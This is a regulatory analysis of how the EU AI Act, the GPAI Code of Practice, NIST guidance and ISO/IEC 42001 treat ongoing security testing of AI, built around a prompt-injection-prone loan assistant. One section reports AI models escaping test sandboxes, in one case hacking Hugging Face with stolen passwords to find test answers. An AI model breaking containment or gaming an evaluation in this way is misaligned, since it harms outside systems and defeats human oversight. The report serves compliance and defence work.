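The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Meta refused to sign because it believed the code restricts innovation, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*.

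Companies that don't sign the code still have to comply with Article 55. They must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. A non-signatory may therefore test its models every nine months or rely entirely on its own staff, if it can convince the Commission that this is enough. The Commission is likely to compare the company's methods with the code, since it has already declared the code adequate. Signatories get a simpler way to show compliance, but signing alone doesn't prove that a company has kept its commitments.

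### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Developers have had to comply with Article 55 since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until a year later. The Commission says it still prefers to start with informal technical talks and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Shortly before those powers took effect, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

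The AI Office can request documents and, if those are insufficient, test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows it to evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, and to appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. Under an implementing regulation in force since 10 August, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), access can extend to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the computers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make a developer switch off logging that would reveal how the evaluators tested the model.

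When the Commission appoints experts, it considers whether they had a contract with the developer or another provider in the previous 12 months. An evaluator that a developer recently paid might therefore be independent enough under the code but not for appointment by the Commission.

If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce it. The European Commission's *Article 93* also allows it to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a developer that intentionally or negligently ignores these requests, gives misleading information or breaches the Act risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily block a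 model based on a provisional finding, before it opens formal proceedings.

### Agents that left their test environments

The first dispute over these powers concerns security tests that went wrong. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the models used previously unknown software flaws and stolen passwords to hack into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in search of the answers to a security test. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and reported on 30 July that three Claude models had also escaped during testing, affecting systems that belonged to three outside organisations.

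The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said they covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

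In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), published two days later, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. A formal investigation would matter because it could end in a fine, since the Commission can use its investigative powers without opening proceedings.

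### Does the research exemption cover such tests?

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development of models before they reach the market. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, notes that this exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, and that it is unclear how the exemption applies to a model that escapes from a test meant to be contained.

The companies have a strong argument from the Act's definitions. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before release. The Act also defines a "provider" as someone who puts a model on the market. The commentary argues that the duties in Article 55 may never begin if a model never reaches the market. An accidental escape also doesn't fit easily into the exception for real-world testing, which the Act defines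 as planned testing of a system outside the laboratory to gather data.

The Commission can reply that Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks that stem from "the development" of a model. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI's position is also weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. Faegre Drinker describes only the other model as unreleased, which implies that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. Using a released model in a laboratory test hardly makes it unreleased, although OpenAI could still argue that the test itself was research.

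Internal use may affect whether the Act applies to the unreleased model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer can place a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service. The exception for some purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk. If staff in the EU were already using the unreleased model in an everyday coding tool, the Commission could argue that the Act applied. That argument would be much harder to make if the model had only ever run in tests. The Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so even if the Commission imposed a fine, the question might take years to settle.

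### What a company can rely on from its supplier

The assistant's maker can benefit from its supplier's tests because it can't realistically find out for itself whether the model could help build a weapon, or whether thieves could steal it from the supplier's data centre. The supplier must also give documentation about the model to companies that build on it. A signatory must reassess the model before releasing a change that seriously alters the systemic risk.

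But much of that work doesn't reach the maker. Signatories send their full reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, after removing sensitive details. The maker may also use a smaller, cheaper model that was exempt from outside evaluation, or one that falls outside Article 55. If a model update made the assistant more likely to follow hidden instructions but didn't affect any systemic risk, the code wouldn't require a new full assessment.

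Even a detailed report on prompt injection would describe a different product from the loan assistant. Suppose the supplier tries 1,000 hidden instructions on web pages, and the model follows five. The loan assistant reads bank statements instead of web pages, has its own instructions, and may use software that turns white text into ordinary text before passing it to the model. Its attack success rate could be ten times higher than the supplier's 0.5% or close to zero, and the maker can't work out which from the supplier's result.

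A supplier's bad test results are more likely than its good ones to hold for an assistant built on its model. If the supplier finds that the model often obeys instructions hidden in documents, the assistant's maker has good reason to restrict the assistant's access to email and customer records immediately. If the supplier finds few successful attacks, the maker still has to test the assistant with the maker's own documents and tools. The maker can make better use of the supplier's results if the contract entitles it to know which version the supplier tested, which attacks it used and how many attempts it made.

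## What does NIST guidance ask for after deployment?

The maker of the loan assistant also sells to banks in the US, where Congress has not passed a general AI law like the AI Act. Guidance from NIST, the federal standards agency, is the nearest thing to a common reference there. NIST asks organisations to monitor AI systems in use and test them regularly, but lets them decide how often to test, how to do it and who does the testing. Most of the guidance is voluntary, although some laws and contracts make parts of it legally binding.

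### The framework's status in 2026

NIST released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023 and has not yet replaced it, though its web page *AI Risk Management Framework* notes that a revision is under way. According to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, one reason for the revision is that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those topics have little to do with attackers, so the security provisions may survive unchanged. NIST could still reorganise them, so a company that maps its tests to the framework's numbered provisions should record which version it used.

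Recent NIST documents refer to "SI systems" because federal agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". President Trump signed an order on 29 September to replace the term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*), so a contract that mentions the AI Risk Management Framework still refers to the same document.

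### What the framework calls for

The framework has four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and accountability across the organisation. Map means working out what a system is for and what could go wrong. Measure means assessing those risks, and Manage means deciding what to do about them. NIST divides each function into numbered subcategories, five of which most directly concern security after release.

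| Subcategory | What it calls for | Evidence that would answer it for the loan assistant |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 1.5 | Plan ongoing monitoring and periodic review of the risk management process, assign roles, and decide how often to review | An approved schedule that names the reviewers, and minutes of their meetings |
| MEASURE 2.4 | Monitor how the system and its components behave in production | Logs of inputs, ratings and tool calls, with a record of how staff handled each alert |
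| MEASURE 2.7 | Evaluate and document the system's security and resilience | Attack test reports that give the version, the attacks, the number of attempts and the number that succeeded |
| MEASURE 2.13 | Evaluate whether the tests and metrics themselves work | A comparison of the scoring software's verdicts with human judgement |
| MANAGE 4.1 | Carry out a monitoring plan that includes user feedback, appeals, incident response, recovery, change management and retirement of the system | The plan, a log of model updates, and records of an incident or a rehearsal |

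MEASURE 2.7 comes closest to red teaming, but it doesn't mention timing. On its own, it would allow the maker to evaluate the assistant and document the results just once, before launch. The framework's introduction to the Measure function calls for testing before deployment and regularly during operation, so a single test isn't enough. Either weekly or yearly testing could count as regular.

Of the five, only GOVERN 1.5 mentions frequency, and it refers to how often the risk management process is reviewed. The maker could comply by having managers meet every January to read the year's incident reports and decide whether quarterly attack tests are still enough. An auditor could tell from the minutes that the managers had considered the testing schedule, but would need the test reports to check whether anyone had followed it.

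Companies can easily overlook MEASURE 2.13, which calls for evaluating how well the tests themselves work, but it matters a great deal for automated testing. Suppose the maker submits 1,000 doctored bank statements, and the scoring software counts 20 successful attacks, or 2%. Staff then check a sample by hand and find that the software misses one in three successful attacks, so the true rate is about 3%. If the maker's policy were to block any release with a rate above 2.5%, the scoring error would have let this one through.

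MANAGE 4.1 links testing to changes in the AI system. A company that manages changes properly records each new language model or connected database and decides whether it calls for a new test. The subcategory doesn't specify which changes call for one.

The wording is loose partly because NIST wrote the framework for organisations of every size and sector. A hospital and a bank can both use the same sentence, but it doesn't give them a test plan. A companion Playbook suggests more concrete steps, and NIST says organisations may use as many or as few as apply to them.

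### Red teaming in the Generative AI Profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1), published in July 2024, is a supplement for systems that generate text, images and other content. Under MEASURE 2.7, it suggests red teaming to assess how well a system resists attacks such as prompt injection, data poisoning and model extraction. Hidden instructions in a bank statement are a form of prompt injection.

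The profile describes red teaming as something organisations can do before or after release, but gives no frequency. It also suggests regularly checking that security measures still work, and verifying that fine-tuning has not weakened a system's safeguards. The fine-tuning check is in effect triggered by a change to the system, so it has the usual weakness that an unannounced update would not prompt it.

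The profile does give a reason to test after release. It warns that organisations may apply pre-deployment tests unsystematically, and that the tests may not match real conditions of use. For example, the maker might test the assistant on clean, typed documents, while applicants upload crooked phone photographs in four languages.

The NIST profile describes red teams made up of specialists, members of the public, both, or people working with AI. It notes that AI-led red teaming can cost less than using human testers alone, and that people and AI may each be better at finding different kinds of harm. It advises further analysis of the results before managers act on them. An automated service would therefore fit the profile, but a company that relied on it alone would be ignoring part of the advice.

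These are all suggestions, and organisations are meant to choose among the profile's more than 200 actions according to their goals and priorities. A company that does no red teaming can still truthfully say that it uses the profile.

### Security controls with blanks to fill in

NIST's general security rules are more specific, though they cover information systems of all kinds. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) is a catalogue of safeguards that organisations adapt to their needs. Two of its controls concern testing over time.

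CA-7, the control on continuous monitoring, requires an organisation to choose its own measures and set its own frequencies for monitoring and for assessing whether its safeguards work. The organisation must also analyse the results, respond to them and report them to named officials. In the control's explanatory text, "continuous" means often enough to support decisions based on risk. For ordinary systems, then, NIST does not require the literally continuous monitoring that the workshop participant asked about.

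CA-8 requires penetration testing, in which skilled people try to break into a system. The organization decides how often to test and which systems to test. NIST recommends CA-7 for every federal system, but CA-8 only for high-impact systems, where a breach could do severe or catastrophic harm. According to the control's explanatory text, penetration testing goes beyond automated vulnerability scanning, so a company that wanted to meet CA-8 with an automated service would have to show that the service does more than check for known flaws.

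Other bodies can set values that NIST leaves unspecified. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, set a minimum of one penetration test a year in its requirements based on the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue. A cloud provider that misses its annual test has therefore breached FedRAMP's requirement rather than NIST's.

Neither control mentions language models. A tester could attack the loan assistant's login page and network, write a thorough report, and never upload a doctored bank statement. The maker might then comply with the wording of CA-8 but learn nothing about the assistant's most distinctive weakness.

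NIST is developing "control overlays" to deal with this problem. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a selection of controls with extra guidance for a particular kind of system. The plan covers generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The loan assistant fits the first two categories because it uses a generative model to predict who will repay.

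Progress has been slow. NIST published the concept paper in August 2025 and hoped to issue the first public draft early in the fiscal year that began that October. In January 2026, NIST (2026) circulated an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI and asked for comments by 13 February, in time for the first public draft. At that stage, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) listed only one publication, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

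A second project applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used set of security goals, to AI. NIST published a preliminary draft of the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, better known as the Cyber AI Profile, in December 2025. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* describes the profile's three focus areas. "Secure" covers the risks of bringing an AI system into an organisation and is the one relevant to the loan assistant. The others cover using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI.

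NIST planned to follow this with an initial public draft in 2026. The project has been renamed, and NIST's page for it, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". Even a finished profile is unlikely to set a testing interval, because the underlying framework describes outcomes. One outcome is that an organisation identifies improvements from security tests and exercises, including those it carries out with suppliers, but the organisation decides how many tests that takes.

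### What specialists told NIST about monitoring

The most direct evidence on why NIST hasn't set an interval comes from the workshops that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts took part, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. They included companies that host models, businesses that deploy them, academics and independent evaluators. Rao and colleagues sorted the participants' comments, and passages from the 87 papers, into six categories of monitoring. Applied to the loan assistant, the categories look like this:

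| Category | What someone might measure |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether its ratings still predict who repays |
| Operations | How often it is unavailable or slow |
| Human factors | Whether loan officers question its ratings or simply accept them |
| Security | How often doctored documents change a rating |
| Compliance | Whether its use still follows lending law and the model supplier's terms |
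| Large-scale impacts | Whether it shifts access to credit across a region |

A product sold as "AI monitoring" could track response times and the accuracy of ratings without recording anything about attacks.

The workshop participants' most general complaint was the lack of trusted standards and guidelines for methods and tools. One described "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Others said it was often unclear what to measure, and that an organisation might not know what to do when it found an anomaly. They also wanted thresholds for when a change in performance should trigger a review. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to set thresholds for their tests before release, but participants had no agreed way of setting them for a system in use.

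One participant also asked whether commercial monitoring tools were available and whether anyone had assessed them. Rao and colleagues report this as a gap in what practitioners know. The question suggests that a buyer in 2025 had trouble finding an independent assessment, and that a bank would need to try a product on its own systems before trusting the results. It is not evidence that the tools are bad, since Rao and colleagues did not test any.

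Participants observed that third-party evaluations are often one-off, and asked how to set up lasting arrangements for outsiders to evaluate systems continuously. They also asked how to balance automated testing with human red teaming. One questioned whether anybody could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring, given how many compliance failures there are.

Some of the obstacles concerned money and staff more than method. Monitoring is expensive, especially when people have to check the results, and participants said developers have little reason to build it unless customers will pay. Organisations without enough experts may monitor the wrong things and become overconfident. With the loan assistant, a bank might reasonably expect the maker to test for prompt injection while the maker assumes the bank's security team is doing it. The workshops also left open the question of who is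 responsible.

This evidence has limits. Rao and colleagues worked from notes, because nobody recorded the workshops, and two reviewers classified the comments. This method can show which problems specialists raised, but not how common those problems are. The papers also stop at June 2025, and Rao and colleagues note that the market for monitoring tools is expanding quickly. Some tools that nobody had assessed by then may have been independently assessed since.

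When NIST released the findings in March 2026, it listed how often to monitor AI systems among the open questions and said in *New Report* that it was still evaluating how best to support organisations. Two months later, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin on the results, lists monitoring, evidence collection and clearer responsibilities for model developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work.

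### No testing interval to certify against

NIST hasn't set a testing interval for AI, so no organization can be certified as meeting one. The AI Risk Management Framework calls for regular testing, SP 800-53 lets organizations set the frequency, and the Generative AI Profile offers suggestions. NIST also doesn't run a certification scheme for the framework.

An outside auditor can still certify the narrower claim that a company follows its own testing policy. If the loan assistant's maker writes a policy of testing every release and cites MEASURE 2.7 as the reason, the auditor can check whether a report exists for each of the 12 releases in a year. A competitor with a policy of testing once a year could obtain the same certificate, so anyone comparing the two would have to read the policies.

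NIST has given some support to the general idea of continuous testing. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that, in its view, supports moving to a "continuous-monitor-and-update" security model for AI. The proof extends the reasoning of the mathematician Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove. The announcement strengthens the case against relying on a single test before release, but it doesn't specify a testing interval, and a research result isn't binding.

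The supporting material for a more exact rule is also unfinished. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, with a focus on agents, and invited comments until 18 December. NIST intends the taxonomy to inform later guides on how to assess and manage the security of these systems. It is useful groundwork because testers need shared names for attacks before they can compare results. NIST researchers have also run experiments on hijacking AI agents, but these create no obligation for companies to repeat them.

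### Federal agencies and their suppliers

The guidance is most binding within the US government. Federal agencies must apply controls from SP 800-53 to their information systems, so CA-7 is a requirement for them, at a frequency each agency sets. A company that runs a system for an agency usually has to apply the same controls under its contract.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) adds rules specific to AI. Its memo M-25-21, as issued in April 2025, gave agencies a year to put minimum safeguards in place for "high-impact" AI, which includes AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions about access to credit. The safeguards include testing before deployment and ongoing monitoring afterwards. Monitoring must include testing and periodic human review where feasible, and agencies must design it to detect changes in the system and in how people use it. An agency that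 can't meet the minimum safeguards and has no waiver must stop using the system.

The memo comes closer to an express duty to keep testing than anything in the voluntary AI framework. A federal lending programme that used the loan assistant would need a plan for detecting an update that made the assistant easier to deceive. But the memo doesn't set a testing frequency or require adversarial methods. It also has its own list of safeguards, so an agency can't comply just by adopting the framework.

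In March 2026, Rao and colleagues still cited M-25-21 as the source of continuous monitoring requirements for federal agencies. OMB can replace such memos quickly. M-25-21 itself replaced a memo issued only a year earlier, so a supplier should confirm which memo applies when it signs a contract.

A companion memo on procurement, M-25-22, directs agencies to cover testing and monitoring in their AI contracts. These terms may matter more to the loan assistant's maker than the guidance behind them, because M-25-21 binds the agency, while a contract can require the maker to supply test results, give notice of new features and let the agency run its own tests.

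Private banks can also write specific testing requirements into their supplier contracts, and they should avoid simply requiring a supplier to "follow the NIST AI Risk Management Framework". If the supplier tested once a year and the bank had expected monthly tests, both could cite the framework's word "regularly". A clause requiring 200 new prompt injection attempts on each release, with a report to the bank within ten days, would leave much less room for dispute.

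### State laws that reward following NIST

A few states give companies a legal advantage for following NIST guidance without requiring it. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the most relevant to red teaming. It protects a company from liability if the company discovers its own violation in one of several ways. One is testing, which the law expressly says includes adversarial and red-team testing. Another is an internal review, if the company substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

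The defence in the Texas law is of limited use because the law mainly prohibits developing or deploying AI for certain harmful purposes, such as inciting self-harm or unlawfully discriminating. A maker that carelessly left its assistant open to prompt injection probably wouldn't violate the law, so it wouldn't need the defence. Because the law refers to the latest version of the NIST document, a company's obligations can also change when NIST revises it.

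Colorado's 2024 AI Act went further by giving companies a defence if they found and corrected a violation through feedback, red teaming or internal review, and otherwise complied with NIST's AI framework or a comparable one. The law concerned algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, including lending, so it would have covered the loan assistant. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026 and kept debating whether to replace it, so a company would need to read the current statute before relying on this defence.

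An older law may give the maker more protection after a security failure. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against certain data-breach lawsuits if their cybersecurity programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, and SP 800-53 is one of the frameworks listed. If an injection made the assistant disclose applicants' records, the maker could point to its use of CA-7 and the test frequency it had chosen. The applicants' lawyers would presumably ask whether anyone had ever tested the assistant on a document containing hidden instructions.

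Courts and regulators can also use voluntary guidance as a measure of reasonable care, even where no statute mentions it. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects that the draft Cyber AI Profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. If that prediction proves right, the maker would have to explain why its testing was reasonable, and a record of how it chose the testing interval would help.

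## What do ISO/IEC 42001 and other AI standards require, and what does a certificate show?

A bank that asks the loan assistant's maker for proof of good practice may well receive a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It is a management system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how well a particular product performs. A certificate shows that an auditor examined how the maker manages AI and found that it met the standard, but not that anyone has tested the current release with a doctored bank statement.

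### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires after release

Clause 9, on performance evaluation, comes closest to requiring ongoing checks. According to the consultancy ISO 42001 Consultant, clause 9.1 requires an organisation to decide what to monitor and measure, which methods to use, and when to measure and analyse the results, and to keep evidence of those results. Tech Jack Solutions, another consultancy, adds that the methods must ensure valid results.

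The clause doesn't list what to measure. The loan assistant's maker could track response times, complaints, and how well the ratings predict defaults, and review all three every quarter. But the requirement for "valid results" rules out some measures. If the maker used the number of complaints from banks to measure resistance to prompt injection, an auditor could object that banks won't complain about attacks they haven't noticed.

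Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at planned intervals. myctrl.tools' *9 — Performance Evaluation*, a breakdown of the clause, distinguishes between checking the management system against the organisation's own requirements and checking it against the standard's. The maker's internal auditor would therefore check whether staff ran the tests that the maker's procedures required. The audit programme must also protect the auditor's objectivity, so the engineer who designs the attack tests shouldn't audit them.

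Clause 9.3 requires top management to review the AI management system. The inputs include progress on earlier decisions, the system's performance, and changes inside or outside the organisation. A newly published attack on document-reading assistants would be one such change. Managers could respond by ordering a test, but they could also record the attack in the minutes and decide that the existing safeguards are enough.

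Other duties appear in clause 8, on operation, which covers AI risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment, as the contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) shows. An organisation must repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed or occur, but people can do this at a desk without attacking the system. NIST's comparison of its own framework with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 matches these three parts of clause 8 with GOVERN 1.5, which covers deciding how often to review risk management, so a maker could use one review schedule for both documents.

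Clause 8 also requires the organisation to verify that its risk treatment is effective. This requirement gives an auditor the standard's best reason to ask for attack results, because it covers whether a safeguard works as well as whether it exists.

### The controls in Annex A

Annex A lists 38 controls, which are specific measures for managing AI. An organisation compares them with its own measures and writes a "statement of applicability", which records which controls it uses and why it leaves others out. Three controls matter most for testing.

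Control A.6.2.4 requires an organisation to define how it will verify and validate its AI systems, and the criteria for doing so. Verification checks whether a product meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification suits the product's purpose. If the specification requires the assistant to ignore instructions hidden in typed PDF files, the assistant might pass verification but fail validation because many applicants upload phone photographs instead. The control doesn't require either check to include adversarial testing.

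Under control A.6.2.6, the organisation defines what the system needs in operation, including at least monitoring, repairs, updates and support. The accompanying guidance gives data poisoning and model theft as examples of AI-specific threats to consider, but doesn't prescribe tests for them.

Control A.6.2.8 requires the organisation to decide at which stages of a system's life to keep event logs, and to keep them at least while the system is in use. Like other live monitoring, these logs can't replace an attack test.

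### How an auditor reaches a decision

ISO writes standards but doesn't issue certificates. Companies hire certification bodies to issue them, and national accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, check whether the certification bodies are competent. Some certification bodies aren't accredited, so a bank that receives a certificate should find out who issued it and whether the issuer is accredited, and by whom.

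ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets the general rules for certification bodies, establishes a three-year cycle. In the first stage of the initial audit, auditors read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready. In the second, they check whether staff follow the procedures in practice. They return for a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year, except in recertification years. The certificate lapses after three years unless the company passes the recertification audit. A company that updates its assistant monthly would release 36 versions during one cycle, and auditors would normally visit for the initial audit and two surveillance audits before returning to consider renewal.

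At each visit, the auditors interview staff and read a selection of records. ISMS.online, a vendor of compliance software, says that auditors checking the corresponding clause of ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, ask what the organisation decided to measure, how it ensures valid results, who takes the measurements and when, and how it uses the results. ISO/IEC 42001 follows the same structure, so an auditor of the loan assistant's maker would probably ask much the same questions.

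Auditors work from samples, so they can miss gaps. If the maker has test records for 11 of the past year's 12 releases and the auditor picks three at random, there is a 75% chance that the auditor won't pick the one without a record. If four releases lacked records, the chance of missing all four would still be about 25%. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires auditors to tell the company at the closing meeting that they worked from a sample and that this introduces some uncertainty.

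ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Their audit teams need to understand AI technology and its risks as well as auditing, and the standard also covers how to calculate audit time. This should make it harder for an auditor who knows only office security to approve an AI company's testing programme. But the standard doesn't require auditors to test AI systems themselves. They can ask to see the results of a prompt injection test, and a competent auditor may notice that the test was weak.

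The general rules also limit how companies may advertise a certificate. Certification bodies must forbid clients from putting the certification mark on a product or using it in any way that implies the product itself conforms. The maker of a loan assistant can truthfully advertise that its management system is certified, but calling the product an "ISO 42001-certified loan assistant" would be misleading.

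### Keeping the certificate without an attack test

In an invented example, the maker hires a security firm to attack the assistant in January, before launch, and fixes the two weaknesses the firm finds. The maker's risk register rates prompt injection as a medium risk and lists two safeguards: a filter for suspicious text and a rule that a loan officer must approve every loan.

After launch, the maker monitors uptime and the accuracy of ratings. Its validation procedure requires an accuracy test on ordinary documents before each monthly release, but an adversarial test only before a new product launches. An internal auditor checks once a year that staff followed this procedure, and managers review the risk register every January. The assistant keeps full event logs.

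The maker could get its certificate and keep it for three years without anyone running another test attack on the assistant. It has decided what to measure and when, and it follows its documented validation procedure. A finding of nonconformity has to rest on a requirement, and neither the standard nor the maker's own rules require quarterly red-team exercises, so an auditor couldn't fault the maker merely for not running them.

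A good auditor could still object. If the maker switched to a new language model in May, the auditor could request the risk assessment that a significant change requires and ask whether anyone had checked that the January conclusions still held. If the register still listed the filter as an effective safeguard, the auditor could ask for evidence that it works with the new model, and a test of the old model would provide little.

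The maker also needs evidence that loan officers catch errors when they approve ratings. If officers accept nearly every rating in a few seconds, their approval offers little protection against a manipulated one. The auditor could sample approvals and ask the maker for that evidence.

The maker might answer these objections without running an attack test, for example by showing that officers re-enter the applicant's income from the original document and that ordinary code calculates the rating from those figures. If the language model can't influence the rating, prompt injection matters much less. The auditor would have to judge whether this argument is convincing, and auditors' judgments differ, so two makers with the same certificate may have faced very different questions.

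A company chooses which parts of its organisation and which AI systems its management system covers, so the maker might have certified the team that builds its customer service chatbot but not the team behind the loan assistant. A bank can check this in the scope statement on the certificate, and it can learn more from the statement of applicability and the latest attack report, if the maker will share them.

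### Why ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create a presumption that the maker complies with the EU AI Act. Under the European Commission's standardisation request, only harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal create that presumption, and the Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001 there for the AI Act.

ISO/IEC 42001 could in principle have become the basis of a harmonised standard. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the consultation draft of the European standard on quality management, notes that a European standards body can write a new standard, or adopt or adapt an existing international one. CEN and CENELEC wrote a new one, and comparing it with ISO/IEC 42001 suggests why.

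ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation set its own AI objectives and criteria for acceptable risk, though the organisation must also consider the effects on individuals and society. The European draft defines quality as compliance with the regulatory requirements that apply to providers. It contrasts this with ISO 9001, the general quality standard, which also takes customers' expectations into account. A provider might therefore fail the European standard even if its customers, such as banks, accepted an assistant that occasionally leaked information.

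An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can cover a company that only uses AI, whereas the European standard is for providers and requires procedures for each AI system they put on the market.

A maker certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can still reuse its procedures for document control, staff competence and supplier management, because the European draft includes an annex that matches its clauses with those of the international standard. The maker would have to fill the gaps between the two, and it couldn't assume that a certifier had already checked those areas.

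### Testing under the European quality standard

The finished version, EN 18286, is the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, and CEN-CENELEC presents it mainly as a way to meet Article 17, on quality management. The October 2025 draft repeats Article 17's requirement on tests and their frequency, and adds details not found in the Act. Drafts can change before publication, so a provider has to check these points against the published text.

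The draft requires a provider to complete validation before it puts a system on the market or into service, "including modifications that are not substantial modifications". On a straightforward reading, the loan assistant's maker would have to validate all 12 of its monthly releases each year, even if the updates are too small to trigger a new conformity assessment.

This comes close to a general change trigger, but it doesn't require 12 rounds of red teaming. The draft requires validation plans and test procedures with numerical limits or other suitable measures of success, and the provider must specify what the system has to achieve in cybersecurity. The provider chooses the method. The maker might rerun 500 stored attacks on each release and commission new attacks only when it changes the language model. A validation plan that tested accuracy but not security would be harder to defend.

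The provider again decides how often to test after development, but it must use the results to evaluate risk.

The draft requires test procedures to be reproducible, which is difficult for language models because their answers vary. A tester can record the version, the settings and the number of attempts so that someone else can check whether the success rate is similar. It is harder to reproduce the work of a human red-teamer who changes tactics after every failure. The maker would need a log of each attempt, and could then add the successful ones to its stored tests.

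The tests must also suit "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the draft defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. The draft's separate cybersecurity requirement would still apply even if a maker argued that a fraudster's attack isn't misuse.

### Suppliers, versions and unannounced changes

The draft also requires a provider to set criteria for choosing suppliers of products and services, monitor their performance and re-evaluate them over time. This expressly includes external suppliers of evaluation and testing. If the loan assistant's maker buys an automated red-teaming service, the maker remains responsible for the tests and must therefore assess whether the service is good enough for the risk involved.

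The supplier of the language model falls under the same rules. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The draft recommends that a provider tell its suppliers what it expects on known vulnerabilities and the disclosure of future ones. It requires the provider to determine which checks supplied components need. A provider could therefore meet the standard's requirements without a promise from the model's supplier to report new weaknesses, but it would still need its own way of checking the model.

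A provider must be able to identify each version of its system and link it to the relevant documents. The draft recommends, but does not require, that the provider also link each version to the specific AI model it contains. Without that link, the provider might be unable to tell whether an attack report applies to the model now in use.

The draft's change management rules cover unintended changes as well as planned ones. A silent update by the model's supplier could count as unintended, at least from the maker's point of view. The maker would have to notice the update and then review its consequences. Running a small set of stored attacks and ordinary applications every night could reveal a shift in behaviour, though the test would be too limited to show that the assistant is secure.

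### The draft standard on AI cybersecurity

EN 18286 leaves much of the technical content to other standards. The one closest to red teaming is CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a May 2026 draft on the cybersecurity of AI systems that supports Article 15 of the AI Act. Its consultation ran until 30 July, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), and the planned publication date is 12 January 2027. Providers can't rely on it for a presumption of conformity until CEN and CENELEC finish it and the Commission cites it.

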